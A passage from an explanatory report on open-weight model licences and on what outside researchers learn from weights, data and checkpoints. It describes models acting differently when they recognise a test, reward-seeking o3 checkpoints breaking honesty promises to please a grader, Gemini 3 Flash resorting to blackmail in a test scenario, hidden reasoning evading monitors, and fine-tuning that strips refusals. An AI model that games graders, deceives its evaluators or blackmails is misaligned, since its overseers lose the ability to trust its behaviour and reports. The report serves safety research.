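Meta has changed its position on the use of model outputs more openly than most companies. Its *Llama 2 Community License* (2023) prohibited using Llama 2's outputs to improve any large language model except Llama 2 and its derivatives. Llama 3 had a similar ban. From Llama 3.1 onwards, Meta allows this use if the new model's name starts with "Llama". In Meta's example, a developer who uses Llama 3.1 405B to generate a synthetic dataset and pretrains a separate model on it must follow this naming rule, even though the new model contains none of Llama's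 weights.

Google's older Gemma models have different terms. Google claims no rights in their outputs, and a dataset of those outputs is not a derivative of Gemma. But a model trained on them "to perform similarly to Gemma" is a derivative, and the use restrictions apply to it too. Whether the restrictions apply could therefore depend on why someone trains on the outputs. A researcher who trains a model to copy Gemma's style of reply is probably making a derivative. The terms are less clear for a researcher who uses Gemma only to label other models' answers, because the resulting reward model learns Gemma's judgements rather than its way of writing.

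Several of these rules can apply to a single rebuild. The larger Skywork-Reward model was built on Gemma 2 27B, so anyone who retrains and releases it must pass on Google's use restrictions. Its original data included answers written by Llama 3.1 405B. Meta says that a developer who used that Llama model to produce training data would have to begin the reward model's name with "Llama". It is uncertain whether this requirement binds someone who only downloaded the finished pairs.

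An open-weight judge avoids these problems only if its licence allows training on its outputs. Gemma 4's Apache licence has no rule against this, and OpenMDW expressly leaves outputs unrestricted. Meta's newer Muse Glimmer also has an Apache 2.0 licence, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. A Llama 2 judge would be easy to preserve and run again, but its labels would be subject to Meta's old ban on using outputs to train other models.

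By August 2026 the dispute had moved beyond private contracts. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The companies object to rivals copying a model's abilities in bulk, but a rule based only on where the training text came from could also cover a university's preference dataset. People who only download published labels have more at stake in legislation than in another contract change, because a law could bind them even if they never accepted a company's terms.

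### How reliable licence labels are

Researchers often check a dataset's licence on its download page, where it is frequently missing or wrong. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their sources. Popular hosting sites gave no licence for over 70% of them, and error rates exceeded 50%. Checking the original publications cut the share with no known licence to about 30%. The correct licences were often stricter than the ones on the hosting sites.

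Licence restrictions can be lost when people build on models. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, examined 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of cases where a project adopted a model, the project's permissive licence dropped restrictions that came with the model. Software can flag many such conflicts, but only if the upstream licences are labelled correctly.

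Even a large company's catalogue can be confusing about licences. NVIDIA lists a "Modified MIT License" for Kimi K3, but Willison notes that Moonshot no longer uses that name. According to the same page, NVIDIA's own Open Model Agreement governs use of the model. A reader who stopped at "MIT" could miss the revenue threshold. It is safest to save the full licence text with the exact version of the file, as Apertus does for its datasets.

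### A mixture of three datasets

Suppose a university group wants to align an Apache-licensed base model with DPO, using 90,000 preference pairs from three sources.

| Dataset | Terms | Can the group republish the pairs? |
|---|---|---|
| A: 40,000 pairs judged by people | Any use, with credit | Yes |
| B: 20,000 pairs from a student project | Non-commercial use, with credit | Yes, under the same limit |
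| C: 30,000 pairs with answers by Llama 3.1 | Gated; training allowed, redistribution banned | No |

The group may train on all three for research, but it can publish only A and B, two thirds of the mixture. It should keep a licence label on every row, because a single "free for any use" label on the combined file would wrongly omit B's restriction. For C, it can publish the row identifiers and the code it used to select them if C's access terms permit that.

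The base model's Apache licence allows the group to release its new weights. A's licence requires credit, which the group can give in the model card. B's licence is non-commercial, and lawyers disagree about whether such a licence on training data also limits the model trained on it, so a cautious group would release the weights for non-commercial use only. The group would also have to check that C's terms allow the release of trained models, since permission to train does not always include permission to release. Because Llama 3.1 wrote C's answers, Meta's rule would require the model's name to start with "Llama", even though the base model has no connection to Meta.

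A company that wanted to sell the assistant could drop B and retrain on the other 70,000 pairs, provided C's terms allow commercial use. If its assistant then refused different requests than the university's assistant did, the missing pairs might be the reason. An independent group could use all three datasets for a closer rebuild, but only while C's publisher keeps granting access.

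## What outside safety researchers can learn from weights alone

Most of the licences described above let researchers download a model's weights and experiment on them, even if the developer has published none of the training data. With the weights, a researcher can measure how the model behaves, examine the calculations behind an answer and change the model to see what happens.

### What a download allows that a paid interface does not

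A company that sells access to a closed model sends back text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few words. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can also record its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Activations can hold information that never appears in the model's answer.

Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models, but the companies choose the training methods and can reject the data. A researcher who has the weights can train the model in any way. For instance, they can train a known bad behavior into it and test whether a detection method finds it.

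Downloaded weights also stay the same, whereas companies update and retire the models they host. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists this among the benefits of open weights.

Researchers can also measure how well safety training survives when someone modifies the model. *TamperBench* (2026), a public toolkit for this, tests 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. It covers harmless fine-tuning as well as deliberate attacks, because both can weaken refusals. It measures general ability as well as harmful answers, because a model that never refuses is less dangerous if it has lost most of its skill.

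### Whether models recognise a test

A safety test is unreliable if the model behaves differently when it recognises the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes testing before release less reliable.

Researchers with the weights can look for this recognition using a linear probe. At each layer, the model represents the text so far as a list of several thousand numbers, h. Researchers record h for prompts from known tests and for prompts from ordinary use. They then fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that this formula gives a value near 1 for the tests and near 0 for the rest:

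P(test) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w · h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, and σ is the sigmoid function from the reward model's formula. If the probe also works on new prompts, the activations contain information that distinguishes tests from ordinary use.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* found that probes of this kind worked on Llama 3.3 70B. The probes also classified existing safety evaluations as tests, which suggests that the model represents those evaluations as artificial. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* covers 11 models. In the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, probes worked best in late layers of the smaller models and early layers of the larger ones, so a researcher who chose a layer using a small model could probe the wrong layer of a larger one.

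A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the information. It may only have picked up a difference in style, such as the tidy wording of test questions. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) therefore changed the activations while the model was running, a method called steering:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the direction in the activations associated with recognising a test, and α sets how far to push the activations along it. A negative α pushes the model away from treating the prompt as a test. In a conference presentation, Abdelnabi reports that steering Alibaba's Qwen3 away from test awareness raised its compliance with harmful requests from 20.1% to 41.8%. The direction of the effect varied between models, so testers could not apply a single correction to all of them.

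If the steering changed only test awareness, an ordinary safety test could understate Qwen3's harmful compliance by about half. But v may also represent something related, such as how suspicious a request looks, and weakening that could raise compliance by itself.

Reasoning models sometimes write that a prompt looks like a test, and developers often report how often this happens. Studies disagree about how these remarks relate to a model's behaviour. According to the literature review in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Aranguri and Bloom found that the remarks often accompany safer behaviour. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing them changed how often a model acted covertly, but Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. In one set of tests on eight such models, covering safety,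 alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions, answers to the same prompt hardly depended on whether the reasoning mentioned a test.

One possible explanation is that a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model built to study this. It was fine-tuned to produce a marker when it infers that it is being tested, and trained not to mention tests in its reasoning. An earlier model's marker was Python type hints (notes about the data a piece of code expects), so it appeared only in code. The new marker works across subjects. Researchers can check a probe against this marker prompt by prompt, although a probe that detects this trained habit may still miss test awareness that arose in some other way.

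### Government tests of open-weight models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used downloaded weights for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It ran the model on its own servers instead of through Z.ai's interface, which also kept its private test questions from the company. To check its setup, it first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores.

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs, CAISI measured 75.3% for GLM-5.2 and 87.1% for Opus 4.8. The gap was wider on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, where GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

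Whether GLM-5.2 refused depended on how CAISI framed the task. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that had it develop a working attack on a web browser's code step by step. CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone who runs the weights can remove the refusals.

Later that month, the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 shortly before its weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the way K3 was hosted limited the institutes to a selection of tests. They estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, ExploitBench, with a wider margin of error than for other models.

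That assessment gives GLM-5.2 an ExploitBench score of 24%, whereas CAISI's earlier report gives 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Z.ai's published weights had not changed, so the difference probably comes from how the institutes ran or scored the test. With a hosted model, an unannounced update could also have caused the difference, and outsiders could not have ruled it out.

Weights-only research is more useful the closer open models are to closed ones, and in hacking ability, at least, the gap is modest. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

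### What the weights leave unanswered

GLM-5.2's weaker score on the private test could mean that questions from public tests leaked into its training data, or only that the model is worse at rewriting programs than at fixing bugs. Searching the training data would help show which explanation is right, as it did for Skywork-Reward, but outsiders cannot do that when a developer publishes only the weights.

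The cause of a behaviour is just as hard to establish. Abdelnabi and Salem showed that steering changes how often Qwen3 complies with harmful requests, but not why Qwen3 is more cautious when it recognises a test. It may have learned this from web pages about AI testing, from example answers that another model wrote, or from training that rewarded refusals. For Qwen3 32B, whose base model is not public, researchers cannot even check whether the behaviour was there before post-training.

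Developers' technical reports fill some of these gaps, but unevenly. It matters for safety whether training rewarded a model for what it wrote in its reasoning, because such rewards could teach the model to leave out an incriminating thought and still act on it. People who monitor the reasoning would then miss the problem. The table shows what developers have disclosed for five open-weight models.

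| Model | Rewards on written reasoning |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | The safety reward model scored the reasoning and the answer; the helpfulness model scored only the answer |
| MiniMax-M1 | A reward model scored the reasoning, and MiniMax had to keep correcting its preference for length |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba filtered the example reasoning but does not specify whether later rewards covered it |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai combined three separately trained specialists and gives few details |
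| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI penalized length but does not specify whether the judge saw the reasoning |

Safety researchers who compared these accounts had to guess at important steps. They assumed that Alibaba had applied preference training to Qwen3's reasoning, partly because Chinese developers have to meet strict government content rules. This uncertainty also affects research on test awareness. If a model's reasoning never mentions a test, the model may not have detected one, or its training may have made it less likely to mention it.

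Missing details also make it hard to learn from a safety measure that fails. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reviews attempts to keep dangerous knowledge out of models by filtering their pretraining data. Several experiments greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks, but OpenAI researchers found that one version of the method did not work for gpt-oss. The reason is unclear, partly because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed.

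### Recovering training data from a finished model

Researchers can recover some of the missing data from the model itself. In *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), Barbero, Gu and colleagues got models to generate text in the conversation format that developers introduce during post-training, without asking for anything in particular. Much of the output closely resembled the models' own training examples.

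The team collected a million such texts from OLMo 2 13B and searched the 939,000 examples in the model's SFT data for the nearest match to each, comparing meaning as well as wording. In one match, the mathematics question and worked solution were the same and only the multiple-choice options differed. The team conservatively estimated that a search for near-identical wording would have missed at least nine in ten of the matches.

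Barbero and colleagues then tested whether the recovered text was good enough to train on. They filtered it with Google's Gemini 2.5 and used about 930,000 examples for SFT on the OLMo 2 7B base model. The table compares the result with their rerun of SFT on Ai2's original data.

| Test | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.2 | 60.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.8 | 78.5 |
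| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 20.8 | 17.1 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 51.1 | 55.3 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 50.3 |

The two models are close on general knowledge, but the one trained on extracted data is far worse at following instructions. The team suspects that too few of the recovered examples involved that skill.

More surprisingly, the method also recovered some reinforcement learning problems word for word from another model, Open-Reasoner-Zero. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its answers and does not directly train it to reproduce the questions. These results make the RewardBench team's suspicion about Magpie Ultra more plausible, because its developers had prompted Llama 3.1 405B in a similar way.

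Extraction is still no substitute for releasing the data. The team recovered some examples far better than others, so a researcher who fails to extract a test question cannot conclude that the model never trained on it. The team could also confirm its matches only because the real training data was public. When the team prompted Qwen2.5 in the same way, the output looked like training examples, but nobody outside Alibaba could check which of them were real.

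The recovered text also lacks much of what a rebuild needs, including the order of the examples and the training settings, and the study did not try to recover preference pairs. The good scores do not prove that the team recovered the original dataset, since a model can also learn a lot from new examples generated by a capable model.

### Whether open weights make developers accountable

The strongest recent statement of the accountability argument is in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai. It argues that outsiders with the weights can look for bugs and biases and compare a developer's claims with the model's behaviour. These outsiders include academics, regulators and civil society groups, whom the developer did not choose. The paper also cites Bengio and colleagues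 for the view that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk of releasing the weights.

Weights help outside researchers most when a claim concerns something an interface does not expose, such as whether safety training survives fine-tuning. CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 contradicted part of Z.ai's account of the model within about a month of release, but CAISI could have checked Z.ai's coding claim through a paid interface, which is how it tested the closed American models.

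The main objection is that the access that lets researchers test safeguards also lets other people remove them. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have already been fine-tuned to disable their safeguards, and that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so defences can only make removing them harder. Tse and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading methods meant to delete dangerous knowledge from models.

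A developer also cannot recall released weights. Casper and colleagues compare GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b. In April 2025, outsiders found that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and that the model encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. If someone found a similar fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but existing copies of the old one would keep working. The GPT-4o case also shows that outsiders can sometimes hold a developer to account without the weights.

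Another objection, this one to the accountability argument itself, is that publishing weights does not oblige anyone to examine them or fix what they find. Tse and colleagues concede that the benefits are "not automatic" and depend on people having the skills and coordination to act. They add that it is unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model to cause harm. The EU's duties to assess risks and report serious incidents apply only to models with systemic risk. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) argue in the *Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods. They add that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to use them.

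Open weights therefore make it easier to detect a developer's false claims about what a model does. They reveal much less about how the developer made it, which is why Casper and colleagues call for openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights.

Private access for selected researchers avoids some of the risks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four closed models, including an unreleased version of Claude, would sabotage safety research when given the role of a research assistant inside an AI company. CAISI measured the abilities of closed American models with some of their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. With this kind of access, researchers can study the most capable models, and developers can fix faults before the public uses a model.

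The drawback is that the developer decides who gets access, what they can do and for how long. Other researchers cannot repeat a test on a version of Claude that never became public, so they have to trust the people who ran the test.

A developer can also provide private access before publishing the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai gave vetted security partners two weeks to test GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights. Tse and colleagues recommend this kind of staged release for models whose risks are tolerable only with extra precautions.

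Private access could cover training material too. A developer that will not publish its data could let vetted researchers search it for test questions or score answers with its reward model. The researchers could then investigate where a behaviour came from, which they cannot do with only a paid interface or downloaded weights. But the accounts of the tests by AISI, CAISI and Z.ai's partners describe access only to models.

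## What outside researchers found with data and checkpoints

Ai2 published both the post-training data for its Olmo models and checkpoints from each stage, so outsiders can look for the cause of a behaviour as well as measure it. Several teams did this in 2026, with much more success on refusals than on other behaviours.

### Predicting what preference pairs will teach

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) asked whether a developer can predict what DPO will teach a model before running it. The researchers are from Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. They used Dolci, the post-training data for Olmo 3, which includes about 260,000 preference pairs.

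The team first fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's SFT examples. It then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into "features". Each feature responds to something fairly specific, such as religious scripture or the stock phrases of a refusal. The team grouped features that tend to activate together, so each group stood for one concept.

For every preference pair, a feature scores +1 if it fires only on the chosen answer, −1 if it fires only on the rejected answer, and 0 otherwise. Averaging these scores over a concept's features gives u, which measures how far the pair favours that concept. The team also sorted the pairs by topic and calculated, for each topic and concept:

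Δ = average u within the topic − average u in all other pairs

Suppose the refusal concept averages −0.3 in pairs about crime stories and +0.1 in other pairs. Δ is then −0.4, so DPO should make the model less likely to refuse requests for crime stories. Subtracting the average for other pairs removes differences found across the whole dataset, such as any that arise because chosen answers are longer and may therefore activate more features.

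To check the predictions, the team ran DPO on the pairs and measured how much each concept's presence in the model's answers changed. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes (an R² of 0.9). A second version of the method, which predicts changes for particular kinds of prompt, reached an R² of only 0.58. Many of those kinds make up about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably.

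The 0.9 probably overstates how well the method would work in practice. The test prompts came from Dolci itself, and both the predictions and the measurements used features from the autoencoder. The figure also comes from Llama 3.1 8B, so it does not show how well the method predicts changes in Olmo 3. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result because it is building the method into Silico, its platform for model developers. The company's summary, *Predictive Data Debugging*, gives only the higher figure.

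These predictions come from the preference pairs, so nobody could have made them from weights alone. Ai2's pairs were enough to run the experiment even on a model from Meta, which has not published its own preference data.

### Tracing harmful compliance to its source

The method also revealed a safety problem in Dolci. In some pairs, the chosen answer complies with a harmful request and the rejected answer refuses it. Many of these requests are presented as fiction. One asks the model to play a rogue AI in a world without ethics and find a dealer who will supply a certain substance.

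Bhalla and colleagues compared four models before and after DPO: Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3.1 32B and two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. For the 70-billion-parameter model, they used the older Tülu 3 preference pairs. DPO made the models comply with more harmful requests, but it also made them refuse fewer harmless ones.

The team then tried to keep the gains from DPO without the loss of safety. One repair was to filter out the suspect pairs. Another, called reward shaping, changes the reward during training:

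r′ = r − λs

Here r is the original reward (the implicit reward in DPO), s measures how strongly an answer expresses an unwanted concept, and λ sets the size of the correction. Reward shaping was the only repair that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Filtering can only stop the model from learning something, whereas a larger λ can make it refuse harmful requests more often than it did before DPO.

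A third repair, inoculation prompting, uses a prompt during training to ask for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model links the behaviour to the prompt instead of adopting it generally. It did not consistently improve refusals.

The method also revealed behaviours that few people would think to test. In one group of pairs, the chosen answers are fan fiction about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, while the rejected answers are polite refusals. After DPO, the model wrote such stories enthusiastically. It also became more likely to praise nonsensical physics theories and invented more web links when users asked about sensitive topics.

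These narrower behaviours were harder to repair. The team's best repairs reduced them on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically significant. Filtering questionable fan fiction out of the preference pairs did not stop DPO from encouraging it, possibly because the SFT data contains many more examples of it.

Bhalla and colleagues found that general sycophancy barely changed with DPO. But in tests by Blank and colleagues, Olmo 3 7B abandoned correct answers far more often after DPO. Both results may be right, because the two teams used different tests and Bhalla and colleagues ran most of their detailed experiments on Llama.

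With only the final weights, Goodfire could have measured how often Olmo 3 complied with harmful requests, but could not have identified which training stage or preference pairs were responsible. In an article by Ai2 (2026), Goodfire's Leon Bergen says "we didn't have to guess which parts of the pipeline contributed", because the team could change one component and compare the result with the official checkpoints. Ai2 has an interest in promoting this work, but the retraining experiments support Bergen's point.

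Goodfire's earlier *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) gives clearer numbers on how well tracing can work. Xiao and Aranguri examined harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. The SFT checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B refused these requests, but the DPO checkpoint often complied. Without the formatting instruction, both checkpoints refused.

To find the pairs responsible for the behaviour, the researchers took each pair and subtracted the model's average activations on the rejected answer from those on the chosen answer. They did the same for the behaviour, subtracting the activations on the SFT checkpoint's refusals from those on the DPO checkpoint's harmful answers. They then ranked all 378,000 pairs by how closely the direction of each pair's difference matched that of the behaviour, with the closest first. Finally, they changed the data and repeated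 DPO from the SFT checkpoint.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Leave out the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

Removing the pairs did not lower scores in mathematics or instruction following, while swapping the answers lowered mathematics scores slightly. The researchers could make the third change only because they knew which model had written each answer.

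Ranking the pairs cost about $30 in computing time. A method based on gradients cost about $320, and having GPT-5-mini read the pairs cost $500. Both were less effective than the $30 method when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but more effective when they removed only a few. Since 30,000 pairs are about 8% of the dataset, this is strong evidence about which part of the data caused the problem, but it doesn't narrow the cause to a few specific pairs.

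### Where Olmo's values come from

*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels) studies how Olmo 3 Instruct 7B's values changed during post-training. The researchers used an existing test of 43,960 questions, each implicitly asking the model to choose between two values, such as "trauma responsiveness" and "luxury". A judge model rated how strongly each answer favoured one value over the other. The researchers then ranked the values with the Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use.

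Safety-related values rose in the ranking during SFT and fell during DPO. The last stage, RLVR, changed the ranking much less. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because RLVR relied on checkable rewards rather than further preferences.

The team also tried to predict the changes during DPO from the data alone. For each value, it calculated:

predicted change = average of (h_chosen − h_rejected) · v

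Here h_chosen and h_rejected are the SFT checkpoint's activations on the chosen and rejected answers in a pair, and v is the direction in the activations that represents the value. The size of the result means little by itself, because v can include features that many values share. The team therefore compared the predicted and actual order of the changes and found a correlation of 0.741, where 1 would be a perfect match.

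This result is less impressive than it looks, because most of the change came from Olmo refusing less often. For many values in the test, the answer that expresses the value most strongly is a refusal, so these values rise and fall together. Sun and colleagues think their method probably detected this one shift rather than predicting many separate values. The study still supports, with a different test, Goodfire's finding that Dolci's preference pairs weaken refusals.

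The SFT and DPO checkpoints showed when the values changed, which the final weights alone could not have done. The predictions also required preference pairs, but even a 1% sample gave similar results. This suggests that the influence on Olmo's values is spread widely across the dataset.

### When Olmo 3 began to mention tests

A probe can show that a finished model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but not when it learned to do so. In *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) looked for the training stage at which Olmo started to write in its reasoning that it might be facing a test. Earlier work by Goodfire and AISI had found such remarks about twice as often in Olmo 3.1 Think 32B as in Olmo 3 Think 32B. Olmo 3.1 differs only in having three more weeks of RLVR, so the extra RLVR seemed the likely cause.

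Bharadwaj and Kirk gave the checkpoints 444 harmful prompts from five safety benchmarks and sampled eight answers to each. At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of the model's reasoning contained such a remark. This figure is uncertain because a base model has to be tested with a prompt format it was never trained on. The rate was far higher during SFT, dropped sharply after DPO and rose again during RLVR, by about 1.5 times on average between the first and last of ten checkpoints.

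The SFT data probably explains the first rise. The researchers compared 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and the DPO data. DeepSeek R1 wrote the SFT answers to these prompts, and 21% of those answers mention a possible test, so Olmo was learning to imitate such remarks.

The fall during DPO is harder to explain. The chosen answers, from Qwen3 32B, mention tests 8% of the time, and the rejected ones, from Qwen3 0.6B, 1.6% of the time. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that Olmo mentioned tests less because most of the chosen answers don't mention them. But DPO trains on the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, which should have made such mentions more common. Some other difference between the two models' answers may have outweighed this one.

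They could not examine the training text for RLVR because Ai2 did not release the answers that Olmo wrote and was rewarded for during that stage. So even one of the fullest releases lacks the material needed to explain the second rise. Someone would have to repeat the expensive run to generate similar answers.

Bharadwaj and Kirk checked whether Olmo behaves more safely when it mentions a test by comparing answers to the same question that did and didn't mention one. Answers that mentioned a test were somewhat more likely to be refusals. The gap seemed to grow during RLVR, but it varied a lot between checkpoints.

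### When removing the blamed examples does not help

Deleting the training examples to which a behaviour has been traced may not remove the behaviour. Rosser, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tested this on Olmo 3 7B. They started from the checkpoint after mid-training and trained a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, on a 1% sample of the SFT data for Olmo 3 Think. Each run therefore took little enough compute to repeat many times.

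The team picked several habits that were more common after SFT, such as telling users that their feelings are valid or presenting both sides of an argument. It used four kinds of method to score each of the 25,000 examples by how much it likely contributed to each habit. It then removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% and trained again.

In most cases this worked no better than removing the same number of examples at random. Refusal was the main exception.

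The scoring methods themselves had some use. In a control experiment, the team mixed 6,000 harmless conversations with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which can make a model trained on them misbehave on unrelated topics. Each method then picked 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method of choosing examples | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
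| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Gradient-based estimate | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Judge model reads each example | 5,837 | 0.0% |

The methods worked here because the misbehaviour had one obvious source, which the habits from ordinary SFT lacked. Training on only coding problems or only reasoning problems produced many of the same habits, even though few of those examples relate to a user's feelings.

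Rosser, Lee and colleagues suspect that SFT mostly puts the model in the role of an assistant, and that the model already associates many of these habits with that role. Olmo 3's mid-training data includes assistant-style conversations. To test this, the researchers gave the mid-trained model the start of an SFT model's answer, cut off just before a habit appeared, and it often went on to show the same habit. The exceptions were refusing requests and validating feelings, which SFT seems to have taught directly.

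This is limited evidence because the team trained only an adapter, and filtering might work differently in a full run. On the team's tests, the adapter produced assistant-like answers 49% of the time, compared with 98% for Ai2's own SFT model.

Sun and colleagues point out a more basic problem with blaming individual examples. Any scoring method will rank some example first, even for a behaviour that no single example caused. After DPO, Olmo began to go along with a user's apparent psychosis. The top-ranked pair favoured complying over refusing, but the lowest-ranked pair favoured refusing, and the scores cannot explain why Olmo learned from the first kind of pair and not the second.

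Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes the same difficulty with Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model. After SFT, Gemini 3 Flash had three traits that Olmo 3 did not: expressing negative emotion when users kept telling it that it was wrong, doubting that the year was 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

The team listed seven possible reasons why filtering fails. The simplest is that the filter misses mild examples of a trait, and the model learns the stronger version from them. Another is that the model infers a whole personality from its training data, including traits that the remaining examples never show. The choice of prompts or pretraining could also be the cause.

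To narrow these down, the team took 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data and trained Gemini 3 Flash's base model on different sets of answers to them. The model still doubted the date and blackmailed when trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. These traits largely disappeared when it was trained on Olmo's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The prompts were the same, so the answers must have made the difference.

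The team then changed only the prompts for which either model's answer mentioned a date, 734 out of 10,000.

| Answers to date-related prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Does the model doubt the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| None, prompts removed | Gemini's | Yes |

With the date-related examples removed, the rest of Gemini's answers shaped how the model handled dates. Replacing the examples instead showed the model the behaviour the team wanted. The same pattern held for blackmail, with 540 role-play prompts. The OLMo 2 results are consistent with this, since swapping the answers in suspect pairs reduced harmful compliance more than removing the pairs did.

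Unlike the other two traits, negative emotion depended much more on the prompts than on which model had written the answers, so the team doubts that a single "Gemini personality" explains all three. The team also rules out subliminal learning as a simple explanation. In subliminal learning, a model picks up traits from unrelated text written by another model that started from the same weights, but Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different weights.

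These studies suggest that refusals are unusually easy to trace and change, because many training examples directly show a model refusing or complying. To change broader habits, developers will probably have more success adding examples of the behaviour they want than searching for examples to delete. Only a team with the training data can try either approach on the original recipe.

### A reward-seeking effect that Olmo 3 did not show

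Reinforcement learning could teach a model to care more about earning a high score than about doing what its developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls such a model a reward-seeker. It is hard to detect because it behaves exactly like a well-intentioned model whenever the system that scores its answers rewards what the developers want.

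The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, got around this by changing what the model believed about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint on synthetic documents with opposite claims. In one set, the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty while the leadership prefers finishing the task. They then gave both copies a task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

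They tested checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that did not include safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so by late in the run the model's honesty depended heavily on its prediction of what the grader would favor. The same tendency rose on average across 14 coding tests, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others.

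OpenAI has not released these checkpoints, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on o3. Olmo 3 is one of the few capable models with public checkpoints from before and after RLVR. On 4 December 2026, vigji (2026) reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that Olmo 3 did not show the effect in an attempt to reproduce it during ARENA 9.0, a training course in AI safety research.

This result counts against the idea that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards always makes a model seek reward. It does not show that the o3 finding was wrong, because the two models differ in too many ways. OpenAI probably used far more reinforcement learning for o3, and the o3 checkpoints had no safety training, whereas Olmo's SFT data includes safety examples. Olmo is also smaller, which may make it worse at working out what a grader rewards and acting on it.

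The synthetic documents might also have failed to change Olmo's beliefs. Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models that other researchers had trained to exploit rewards. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. If the method detected a similar increase in an Olmo model trained the same way, the negative result would be much more convincing.

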